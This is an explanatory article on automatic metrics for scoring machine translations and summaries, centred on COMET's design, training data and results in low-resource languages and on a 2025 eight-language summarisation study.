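# COMET as a learned metric for generated text in low-resource languages, and whether metrics trained for summarisation would do better

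## How automatic scores for generated text are computed and checked

An automatic metric is a program that scores machine-written text, such as translations and summaries, in place of human raters. Researchers use metrics because human rating is slow and expensive. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one 2003 summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours. A metric is useful only as far as its scores follow the ratings people would give, and researchers have checked this much less often for languages other than English. COMET, a neural metric released in 2020, learned to score translations from human ratings of earlier translations. Researchers have since tried it on summaries and on languages with little text or few ratings.

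Scoring can involve three texts: the source, which the system receives; the output, which the system produces; and the reference, which a person writes for comparison. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the source is a question typed in Chinese, the faulty output is "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?" and the reference is "Is there any good Jamaican food in Cambridge?" In summarisation, the source is usually a news article and the reference is a short summary written by a person. Most metrics compare the output with the reference. A reference-free metric uses only the source and the output, which helps when nobody has written a reference.

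### Four kinds of metric

The oldest metrics still in wide use count n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words that output and reference share. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, published in 2002, proposed a precision measure for translation: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A plain count is easy to fool. The output "the the the the the the the" would score seven out of seven against a reference that contains "the" twice, so BLEU clips the count at two and gives 2/7. It does this for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, and multiplies by a penalty for brevity:

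$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the total length of the outputs and *r* is the total length of the references. Outputs half as long as their references lose about 63 per cent of their score.

ROUGE is the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall rather than precision, as the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The two can treat word order differently. Lin points out that, against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 rates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" equally, because each shares one word pair with the reference. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

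Metrics that count matching whole words can give a nearly correct Turkish sentence the same score as a wrong one. Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it adds endings to a stem, so the single word *evlerinden* means "from their homes" (*ev* is "house"). If the reference is *çocuklar evlerinden ayrıldı*, "the children left their homes", then the output *çocuklar evden ayrıldı*, "the children left home", is nearly right, while *çocuklar okuldan ayrıldı*, "the children left school", is wrong. Both outputs match two of the reference's three words, so each has a ROUGE-1 of 0.67. Both have a ROUGE-2 of zero, because the middle word differs and so neither pair of adjacent words matches.

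chrF does better on this example because it counts runs of characters and combines precision and recall into one F-score. In the middle word, *evden* shares three two-letter sequences with *evlerinden* (*ev*, *de* and *en*), and *okuldan* shares none. Indirect evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Evaluating Multiway Multilingual NMT in the Turkic Languages* (2021) compared BLEU with chrF on the same translations. For translations into non-Turkic languages, the two scores had a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 is perfect). For translations into Turkic languages, the correlation fell to 0.87, and a given BLEU score went with a higher chrF. The researchers suspected that BLEU underrates Turkic translations, but they had human ratings for too few language pairs to settle it. chrF is not neutral between languages either. *Building Machine Translation Systems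 for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports that the writing system affects the score, and that the doubled letters of Oromo spelling may inflate it.

Counting characters does not help with a true paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, take the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy is an embedding metric. A pretrained language model, the encoder, turns each word or word piece into a vector that depends on the sentence around it, and words of similar meaning tend to get vectors that point the same way. BERTScore takes each piece of the reference, finds the most similar piece of the output by cosine similarity, and averages these best matches to get recall. The same step in the other direction gives precision:

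$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The vectors $x_i$ belong to the reference and $\hat{x}_j$ to the output, all scaled to length one. No human rating enters the calculation.

*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) uses the same sort of vectors as BERTScore but matches them differently. It gives each word of the output a weight, then finds the way to move all of that weight onto the words of the reference with the least total movement, measured by the distances between the words' vectors. BERTScore can match several words to the same partner and leave another word unused, whereas MoverScore has to place every word's weight somewhere and can split it among several partners.

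A learned metric also starts from an encoder, but its developers then train it to predict human ratings. Many of these ratings come from the annual WMT machine translation conference and use direct assessment (DA), in which a person rates one translation on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET is one such metric. It reads the source, output and reference through a multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), and predicts the rating. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of translation into Ghanaian languages, reports that learned metrics clearly beat BLEU in the 2022 WMT comparison, where BLEU came near the bottom. However, before COMET existed, Zhang and colleagues warned that learned metrics need costly ratings and may generalise poorly to a new domain, even within one language and one task.

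An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts to rate an output, often with the same instructions and scale as the human raters. It needs no further training, so it is easy to set up in a new language. How well it handles that language depends on the text it was trained on, which developers often do not describe in detail.

### Testing a metric against human ratings

To test a metric, researchers collect outputs, have people rate them, score the same outputs with the metric, and compute a correlation between the two lists. Three coefficients are common, and all run from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

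$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. Kendall's tau compares the outputs two at a time. It subtracts the number of pairs that the metric puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs. Suppose that four outputs receive these scores:

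| Output | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.85 |
| B | 70 | 0.70 |
| C | 60 | 0.75 |
| D | 20 | 0.50 |

Four outputs make six pairs. The metric orders five of them as the raters did and reverses B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho for the same table is 0.80 and Pearson's *r* is 0.96, so values of different coefficients cannot be compared directly. Output D is far below the rest, and without it Pearson's *r* drops to 0.79. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats a warning from earlier work that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate *r* arbitrarily.

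The level of the comparison matters even more than the coefficient. At segment level researchers correlate scores of single outputs. At system level they first average each system's scores over the whole test set and then correlate the averages. With *n* sources and *m* systems, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes the two as

$$r_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} C(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{sys}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

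where *C* is any of the coefficients above, $X_i$ and $Y_i$ hold the human and metric scores of the *m* outputs for source *i*, and the bars mark each system's average. Other studies pool all single outputs into one correlation.

System-level correlations are higher than segment-level ones because averaging reduces noise. If systems differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the human rating and metric score of each output both have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation over single outputs is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.20. Averaging over 100 outputs per system reduces the error variance from 100 to 1, which raises the correlation to 25/26, or 0.96. Papineni and colleagues built BLEU on this principle. If every reference reads "economy of East Asia", BLEU penalises the fluent output "East Asian economy", and they relied on such errors to cancel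 out over a corpus. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that for translation into English in 2018, BLEU's Pearson correlation was above 0.9 at system level and below 0.5 at segment level. Averaging does not remove an error that a metric repeats on every output, such as scoring long sentences too high.

High system-level correlations can also rest on very few systems. The BERTScore experiments on Turkish-to-English translation compared only five, and the correlation was 0.79 for the precision version and 0.05 for the recall version. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, kept only pairs of summarisation systems with close scores, the comparison developers usually face, and found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement fell to near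 zero. The level of evaluation can also change which kind of metric performs best. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at system level, but older metrics that use a reference did better on single segments.

Human ratings contain errors of their own, and these limit the correlation that any metric can reach. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree:

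$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. If $D_o$ is 0.6 and $D_e$ is 1.0, alpha is 0.4. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It works for any number of raters and can be computed when some ratings are missing.

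Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, used another measure of rater agreement, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. It ranged from about 0.47 for English to about 0.8 for German. Metrics also scored higher in the languages where raters agreed more, and the researchers suspected this was mostly because the ratings were cleaner. A metric's low correlation in a language may therefore be due to the raters as much as the metric. The best metrics beat the single-rater correlation by more than 0.10, which is possible because an average of several raters is steadier than any one of them.

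### Little text, few ratings

Embedding metrics and learned metrics depend on encoder coverage, meaning which languages were in the encoder's pretraining text. Multilingual BERT, the encoder behind many BERTScore figures, covers 104 languages. It still returns vectors for other languages, because its tokeniser can split unfamiliar words into fragments in its vocabulary, but it has had no training text from which to learn what those fragments mean in those languages. Related languages and borrowed words may help a little. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) added a separate test on Bemba to English because the encoders of COMET and MetricX, another learned metric, supported all the paper's main language pairs. *When Does Monolingual Data Help Multilingual Translation* (2023) had already called COMET's reliability for low-resource languages unclear,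 since a large earlier check had used only high-resource ones.

"Low-resource" can mean that a language has little text for pretraining or that it has few human ratings. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) uses the first sense and sets the threshold at 0.1 per cent of the training tokens of the language model GPT-3. Turkish falls below that threshold, although Koto and colleagues note that both of their multilingual encoders were trained on it. *SEAHORSE*, a collection of rated summaries, notes that such ratings are scarce outside English. Many languages have little text and few ratings, but some have plenty of text and no rated summaries. For those languages, an embedding metric may work well, while a learned metric has to borrow ratings from other languages.

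A learned metric may do well in a low-resource language for several reasons. Training on human ratings of any kind may be enough, or it may help that the ratings came from the same task (task-specific training) or the same language (in-language training). Another possibility is that the encoder was pretrained on a lot of text in the language, in which case an embedding metric with the same encoder should do nearly as well.

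Mondshine and colleagues tested COMET on summaries in eight languages. They reported that in the low-resource languages it agreed with human raters better than the other metrics did, and they attributed this to its training for evaluation. They also hypothesised that a metric trained specifically to evaluate summaries would do better still.

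## COMET: its training data, its design and its first results (2020)

COMET (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Translation) comes from Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon. In 2019, the WMT organisers had reported that metrics correlated poorly with human ratings of single sentences and failed to tell the best translation systems apart. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) responded to these weaknesses by building a shared design and codebase, which they used to train three models, each on a different kind of human judgement.

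### Editing effort, marked errors and ratings

COMET-HTER was trained to predict how much editing a machine translation needs, as measured by the human-mediated translation edit rate (HTER). A translator corrects the machine translation with as few changes as possible, and HTER is the number of edits divided by the length of the corrected text. Three edits in a corrected sentence of twelve words give an HTER of 0.25, and lower is better. The data came from QT21, a public collection of 173,000 tuples, each with a source, a machine translation, a reference and a corrected translation. The sentences come from information technology and the life sciences, and were translated from English into German, Czech and Latvian and from German into English. The model did not have access to the corrected text when predicting HTER.

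COMET-MQM learned from marked errors. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM), trained annotators mark each error in a translation and grade it as minor, major or critical. Unbabel's in-house version turns the counts into a score:

$$\text{MQM} = 100 - 100 \cdot \frac{I_{\text{minor}} + 5\, I_{\text{major}} + 10\, I_{\text{critical}}}{\text{sentence length}}$$

One major error in a ten-word sentence gives a score of 50, and one critical error gives 0. The paper's printed formula has the 100 in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because a critical error in ten words would then lower the score by only a hundredth of a point, although the paper gives the range as minus infinity to 100. For training, the researchers divided the scores by 100 and raised negative values to 0. The training data were 12,000 customer-support chat messages translated from English into 12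 languages and regional variants, with only 370 translated into Turkish.

COMET-RANK learned from WMT's direct assessment (DA) ratings of news translations. Single ratings are noisy, and Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) say in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* that an accurate score needs 15 or more per translation, which was more than WMT could collect. The organisers therefore used the ratings only to rank pairs of translations of the same sentence. If two ratings were more than 25 points apart, the translation with the higher rating counted as better, and they discarded closer pairs. For Kazakh-to-English translation in 2019, 1,000 source sentences with about 11 rated translations each made 55,000 pairs, of which 27,094 had ratings more than 25 points apart.

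Rei and colleagues trained COMET-RANK on the pairs from 2017 and 2018 and kept those from 2019 for testing. The training pairs included 1,605 of translations into Turkish, but none involving Gujarati, Kazakh or Lithuanian. The 2019 test included all three, so it shows how a learned metric performs in a language for which the metric had no ratings.

### The estimator, step by step

COMET-HTER and COMET-MQM share one design, the estimator. Its encoder, the smaller "base" version of XLM-R, processes source, output and reference separately. For each token (a word or part of a word) the encoder produces a vector at every one of its layers. Zhang and colleagues had found with BERTScore that the last layer is often not the best one for evaluation, so the estimator mixes the layers with learned weights:

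$$e_j = \mu \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, e_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell = 1$$

Here $e_j^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token *j* at layer $\ell$, and $\mu$ is a learned scale. The layer weights start out equal. Training drops each layer at random with a probability of 0.1, which keeps the model from relying on a single layer. The estimator then averages the token vectors of each text to get one vector each for the source (*s*), the output (*h*, for hypothesis) and the reference (*r*).

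From these three vectors it builds a longer one:

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,]$$

The semicolons join vectors end to end, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The products and absolute differences show where the output agrees with or differs from the source and the reference. The list leaves out the source vector itself, so the source affects the score only through its comparison with the output. Adding the source vector to COMET-HTER improved the correlation in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and the average gain in those was 0.0009.

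A small network with two hidden layers, the feed-forward regressor, turns *x* into one number $\hat{y}$. Training reduces the average squared distance between this number and the human score *y*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Real vectors in XLM-R base have 768 numbers, but two are enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that the output has two tokens and the encoder has two layers, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a scale of 1. The first token has the layer vectors (1.0, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.4), which mix to (0.85, 0.30). The second has (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.0), which mix to (0.75, 0.10). Their average is *h* = (0.8, 0.2). Let the same steps give *r* = (0.6, 0.4) for the reference and *s* = (0.5, 0.5) for the source. Then:

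| Part of *x* | Value |
|---|---|
| *h* | (0.8, 0.2) |
| *r* | (0.6, 0.4) |
| *h* ⊙ *s* | (0.40, 0.10) |
| *h* ⊙ *r* | (0.48, 0.08) |
| \|*h* − *s*\| | (0.3, 0.3) |
| \|*h* − *r*\| | (0.2, 0.2) |

The regressor receives these twelve numbers. If it were a simple rule that started from 1 and subtracted half of each of the four differences, the score would be 1 − 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. With a human score of 0.7, the squared error would be 0.04, and training would adjust the weights to reduce it. For the first pass over the data, the researchers trained only the regressor and held the encoder and the layer weights fixed. They then trained everything, with a lower learning rate for the encoder so that it would keep what it had learned in pretraining.

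### The ranking model

COMET-RANK has the same encoder and pooling but no regressor. Each training example contains a source, a reference, a better output $h^+$ and a worse output $h^-$. The loss pushes the better output closer to both the source and the reference than the worse one is, by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; d(s,h^+) - d(s,h^-) + \epsilon\} + \max\{0,\; d(r,h^+) - d(r,h^-) + \epsilon\}$$

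The function *d* is the straight-line distance, and the researchers set $\epsilon$ to 1. With *s* and *r* from the example above, $h^+$ = (0.8, 0.2) and $h^-$ = (1.1, −0.1), the better output lies 0.42 from the source and 0.28 from the reference, and the worse one lies 0.85 and 0.71 away. The better output is already closer to both, but only by 0.42 in each case, which is less than $\epsilon$. Each half of the loss is therefore 0.58 and the total is 1.15, so training continues to pull the two outputs apart.

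To score a new output, the model takes the harmonic mean of its two distances and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$f = \frac{2\, d(r,h)\, d(s,h)}{d(r,h) + d(s,h)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+f}$$

In the example the better output scores 0.75 and the worse one 0.56. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers and is zero if either is zero. An output that copies the source would therefore get a perfect score of 1, whatever the reference looks like. This matters little for translation, because systems seldom leave a whole sentence untranslated, but it would matter for summaries, where copying the source is an easy way to fail.

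### What the training aims at, and what it takes for granted

Unlike BERTScore, COMET is trained on human ratings, which shape the whole model, including the encoder. Rei and colleagues argued that human judgements reflect more than similarity of meaning, so a metric that measures only similarity can match them only up to a point. But every rating in COMET's training data is of a translation, and its design fits translation in several ways that do not carry over to other generated text.

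COMET's inputs are single sentences or short messages. In all three training sets, the average reference had between 8 and 29 tokens. Because the estimator averages all token vectors into one, a wrong word makes up a tenth of the average in a ten-token sentence but a hundredth in a hundred-token summary. For longer texts, Unbabel scored each sentence and averaged the scores, weighted by length. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, found that these averages had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of whole documents of 0.67 for English to Czech and 0.53 for English to German. This method is possible in translation because each output sentence has its own source sentence, whereas a sentence in a summary may condense several paragraphs.

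In translation, the source is in another language and has the same content as a good output. A large difference between *h* and *s* is therefore a sign of a bad translation, which the regressor can learn. A good summary leaves out most of its source, so the same difference is only a weak sign of its quality. The human score is also a single overall judgement, whereas raters of summaries often score qualities such as coherence separately. Mondshine and colleagues applied COMET to summaries despite these differences.

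### Results on the 2019 translations

Each metric scored the pairs of translations from WMT 2019, and its agreement with the human raters was measured with a version of Kendall's tau that counts a tie as an error. A tau of 0.693 means that the metric ordered about 85 per cent of the pairs as the raters did, and 0.358 means about 68 per cent. The table gives the results for the three languages missing from COMET-RANK's training ratings. YiSi-1 is an embedding metric that did very well in the 2019 task, and BLEURT is a learned metric that can score only English outputs.

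| Metric | English to Gujarati | English to Kazakh | English to Lithuanian | Gujarati to English | Kazakh to English | Lithuanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.463 | 0.363 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.249 |
| chrF | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.438 | 0.240 | 0.323 | 0.304 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.376 |
| BERTScore with XLM-R base | 0.584 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.354 | 0.356 |
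| BLEURT (large) | – | – | – | 0.313 | 0.372 | 0.388 |
| COMET-HTER | 0.552 | 0.508 | 0.577 | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.364 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.564 | 0.534 | 0.574 | 0.282 | 0.339 | 0.368 |
| COMET-RANK | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.665 | 0.341 | 0.358 | 0.407 |

COMET-RANK scores highest for translation from English into Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian. Its lead is large for Kazakh, with 0.693 against 0.546 for YiSi-1, and small for Gujarati. For translation into English, it leads for Gujarati and Lithuanian but not for Kazakh, where it scores 0.358 against 0.440 for YiSi-1.

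The comparison with YiSi-1 for Kazakh to English is probably unfair, because the two metrics seem to have been scored on different test sets. Rei and colleagues copied YiSi-1's figures from the official report, whose test set had 27,094 pairs, but the appendix to the COMET paper lists only 9,728. The counts also differ for Gujarati, Finnish and Russian into English, but they match for translation from English. Even without YiSi-1, COMET-RANK does not lead for Kazakh to English, since BLEURT scored 0.372 in its large version and 0.383 in its smaller one.

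Rei and colleagues wrote that their three models outperform all other metrics "across the board" for translation from English, but their tables don't fully support this. Another metric did better in six of the 24 comparisons (three models in eight languages). COMET-HTER scored below BERTScore, an embedding metric, for Gujarati, Kazakh and Russian. COMET-MQM did so for Gujarati and Kazakh, and COMET-RANK for Russian (0.580 against 0.599). Of these three languages, only Gujarati and Kazakh are low-resource.

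Comparing COMET with the BERTScore row shows what the ratings add, because both use the XLM-R encoder, whose pretraining text included Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian. Training on DA rankings from other languages (COMET-RANK) raised tau over BERTScore by 0.03 for Gujarati, 0.16 for Kazakh and 0.15 for Lithuanian, so ratings of translations can help in a language that has none. Training on editing effort or marked errors gave no such gain for Gujarati or Kazakh. Those ratings came from technical texts and chat messages, whereas COMET-RANK was trained on news translations with the same kind of rating as the test.

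For Unbabel's WMT 2020 entry, Rei and colleagues trained three estimators with the large version of XLM-R, one on HTER, one on MQM and one directly on DA. Comparing them makes it easier to separate the effect of the rating type from that of the model design. The HTER, MQM and DA models reached 0.569, 0.546 and 0.585 for English to Kazakh, and 0.587, 0.580 and 0.617 for English to Gujarati. DA did best, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. COMET-RANK reached 0.693 for Kazakh with a smaller encoder, so much of that result is due to its ranking design. That design also suited the test unusually well, because the training and test pairs were selected by the same 25-point rule.

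At system level that advantage disappeared, and COMET-RANK did worse than the estimators. The researchers thought this was because it had trained only on clear differences and had trouble with close ones. When they took just the five best systems for each language pair, the average tau was 0.65 for the DA estimator, 0.55 for COMET-RANK, 0.45 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEU. The standard deviations across language pairs were 0.2 to 0.4, so the order of the metrics in the middle means little. Unbabel built its later models on the estimator.

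### What the source adds

COMET's main novelty was its use of the source. To measure its value, Rei and colleagues trained two versions of COMET-RANK on the 2017 data, one with the source and reference and one with only the reference, and tested both on the 2018 data. For translation from English, the source raised tau by 0.02 to 0.05 (into Turkish, from 0.539 to 0.563). For translation into English, it raised tau by 0.11 to 0.16 (from Turkish, from 0.128 to 0.260).

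The larger gain combines two effects: the information in the source and exposure to English during training. All the 2017 pairs were translations from English, so the version without the source was trained on no English text and then tested on English output. The version with the source had at least trained on English source sentences. The gain of 0.02 to 0.05 is a better estimate of how much the source itself helps the metric. Even that estimate applies only to translation, where source and output should mean the same.

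### COMET-22 and its million ratings

Most studies of COMET on other tasks and languages use a later model, COMET-22, whose name is ambiguous. In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) used the name for their WMT 2022 entry, which combined an estimator trained on DA with a tagger trained mainly on MQM data to score the sentence and mark wrong words. Unbabel released the DA estimator alone as wmt22-comet-da, and this is what people usually mean by COMET-22.

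The DA estimator alone is clearly weaker than the combination. On expert error annotations for three large language pairs, the combination had an average Spearman correlation of 0.437. The DA estimator had 0.384, slightly below Unbabel's entry from the previous year. The DA estimator picked the better of two systems 63 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the combination, 68 per cent for BLEURT and 53 per cent for BLEU. The 2022 paper's results for COMET-22 therefore do not apply to the model that most people run, which is the DA estimator. It still became the default in March 2023, when Unbabel (2023) reported that it beat the 2020 model in all four text domains of the WMT 2022 test.

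The training data were DA ratings from 2017 to 2020. They may stop there because WMT withheld the ratings from 2021 after finding bugs in the scores. *The Inside Story* (2023), a study of how such metrics reach their scores, reports 1,027,155 ratings over 36 language pairs. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) counts only the WMT ratings from those years and reports 950,069 over 32 pairs. The difference probably comes from MLQE-PE, a separate set of DA ratings. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), which introduced versions of COMET for African languages, also lists MLQE-PE in the model's training data. The four extra pairs would then be English to Marathi, Sinhala to English, Nepali to English and Romanian to English.

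The ratings are very uneven across languages:

| Language of the rated output | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 529,916 | 51.6% |
| German | 125,419 | 12.2% |
| Chinese | 90,805 | 8.8% |
| Czech | 74,741 | 7.3% |
| Russian | 62,749 | 6.1% |
| Marathi | 26,000 | 2.5% |
| Kazakh | 8,219 | 0.8% |
| Tamil | 7,890 | 0.8% |
| Gujarati | 6,924 | 0.7% |
| Turkish | 5,171 | 0.5% |

Seven other languages account for the remaining 9 per cent or so. None of the 36 pairs includes Arabic, Hebrew or an African language. For these languages, COMET-22 relies on ratings from other language pairs and on what its encoder learned in pretraining. The encoder is XLM-R large, and the whole metric has 581 million parameters. According to the model card of Unbabel's *wmt22-comet-da*, results are unreliable for languages that were not in XLM-R's pretraining. The card's list of pretraining languages includes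 Basque, Hausa and Swahili, but not Maltese or Yoruba.

COMET is also limited by the quality of its ratings. Most DA ratings come from crowd workers and other non-professionals, and Rei and colleagues tested on expert annotations because they cited evidence that such ratings are too noisy to rank very good systems. A COMET score of 1 stands for a perfect translation and 0 for one no better than chance, but in practice the scores cluster near the top of the scale. *The Inside Story* found an average of 0.856 for English to German, where a translation scoring 0.669 was among the worst 5 per cent.

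*The Inside Story* also examines how training on ratings changes the encoder. It compares word vectors from the output and the reference to predict which words experts had marked as errors. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a wrong word is scored as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Vectors from XLM-R before any training on ratings reached 0.664, and vectors from COMET-22 reached 0.679. Most of the ability to locate errors was thus already present in the pretrained encoder. The test covered only English, German, Russian and Chinese, which are all high-resource languages, and it measured how well the vectors locate errors, not how well they predict overall translation quality.

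Work in 2022 found COMET less sensitive than chrF, a simpler metric, to wrong numbers and names. Rei and colleagues suspected that models with a reference rely on the words the two texts share and overlook small changes, such as a different name or number. When they tested the parts of their entry on deliberately damaged translations, the DA estimator did worst. To make COMET more sensitive to such errors, Glushkova and colleagues compared the output with the reference token by token, labelled each token as matching or not, and gave COMET the labels as extra input. This raised its accuracy from 93.7 to 96.2 per cent on a set of English translations with one planted error each, compared with 87.2 per cent for chrF.

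### Later models

Unbabel's *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) needs no reference. Its encoder processes source and output together as one text, so it can compare their words directly instead of first reducing each text to a single vector. The 2023 versions have 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) uses encoders of the same two sizes to mark the faulty stretches of a translation and grade them as minor, major or critical. It works with the source, the reference or both, and trained on about a million DA ratings and 176,000 samples with MQM annotations, including some artificial errors. Google's MetricX has a similar purpose. Its 2023 version started from mT5, a multilingual model that generates text, and also trained first on DA and then on MQM. Unbabel has since added DocCOMET, which takes the surrounding sentences into account. In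 November 2025, *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues) gave the metric a second translation of the same source for comparison, which raised tau on single segments from 0.079 to 0.118. Older models remain in use, and *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) still calls wmt22-comet-da the flagship DA model of the family.

In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) retrained the 2022 CometKiwi model with the same encoder but with new DA ratings of translations from English into five Indian languages. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose in all five, including from 0.394 to 0.505 for Hindi, from 0.549 to 0.641 for Tamil and from 0.577 to 0.661 for Gujarati. It changed little for English to German (0.413 to 0.422) or for Hebrew to English (0.619 to 0.610), a pair with no training ratings in either version. Using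 an encoder about twenty times larger, trained on the same ratings, added 0.044 for Telugu and 0.029 for Tamil but nothing for Gujarati. For these languages, new ratings in the language raised the correlation more than a much larger encoder did. However, the new ratings came from the same campaign as the test data, so some of the gain may reflect a shared pool of raters and systems.

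## COMET on summaries in eight languages (2025)

To find out which metrics follow human ratings of summaries outside English, Mondshine and colleagues collected about 20,000 ratings in eight languages and compared n-gram metrics, embedding metrics, an LLM judge and COMET-22 against them. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025. In the published abstract, they rank COMET above the other neural metrics throughout, and above n-gram metrics in low-resource languages. Their results for individual languages support only part of these claims.

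### Languages, summaries and ratings

The researchers chose two languages from each of four types, because a metric that matches whole words should have more trouble when a single word combines several units of meaning. In isolating languages, such as Chinese, most words consist of one morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning. Agglutinative languages join several morphemes with clear boundaries, as in the Turkish *evlerinden*. Fusional languages merge them, so the ending *-ó* of Spanish *habló* ("he or she spoke") marks both the past tense and the third person singular. The researchers divided fusional languages into low and high by how much they merge morphemes. In each pair they labelled one language high-resource and the other low-resource, mostly by its share of GPT-3's training tokens.

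| Language | Type | Label | Share of GPT-3 tokens | Ratings | Mean coherence (1–4) | Alpha for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | isolating | high | 0.099% | 1,504 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Yoruba | isolating | low | 0.000% | 1,296 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| Japanese | agglutinative | high | 0.111% | 188 | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Turkish | agglutinative | low | 0.059% | 2,200 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Spanish | low fusional | high | 0.773% | 1,464 | 3.2 | 0.42 |
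| Ukrainian | low fusional | low | 0.008% | 2,212 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| Arabic | high fusional | high | 0.031% | 1,352 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| Hebrew | high fusional | low | 0.008% | 1,284 | 3.8 | 0.71 |

The ratings column adds up to 11,500. That fits the stated total of about 20,000 if each entry stands for two scores, one for each quality the raters judged.

The researchers took 400 news articles per language from XL-Sum, a multilingual collection of articles with human-written summaries, or from HeSum for Hebrew. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarised every article, and the human-written summaries served as references. Average output length ranged from 54 tokens in Chinese to 188 in Japanese, whereas the references in COMET's first training sets averaged 8 to 29 tokens.

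In an earlier round, the raters gave nearly all summaries similar scores, which left little variation for a metric to predict. The researchers therefore deliberately damaged a third of the summaries. To harm coherence, they reordered sentences and replaced words with their dictionary forms, so that "The athletes are preparing for the championship" became "The athlete be prepare for the championship". To harm completeness, they swapped the names of people and places and inserted a sentence from an unrelated article. They had no lemmatiser (a program that finds dictionary forms) for Chinese, Japanese and Yoruba, so they deleted random words and replaced conjunctions instead.

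This damage probably favours COMET-22, because it was trained on ratings of translations, and broken grammar is a common fault of bad translations. A metric that can detect a planted error may still fail to rank the fluent, undamaged summaries that a developer usually has to compare.

The raters were 36 people, some from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and some linguistics students. They read the article and both summaries, answered a comprehension question, and scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence (grammar and readability) and completeness (how well it covers the main ideas). Three people were meant to rate each summary, and the researchers averaged their scores. The researchers paid $2.50 for five pairs of summaries and expected this to take 10 to 15 minutes, or two to three minutes for each article and its two summaries.

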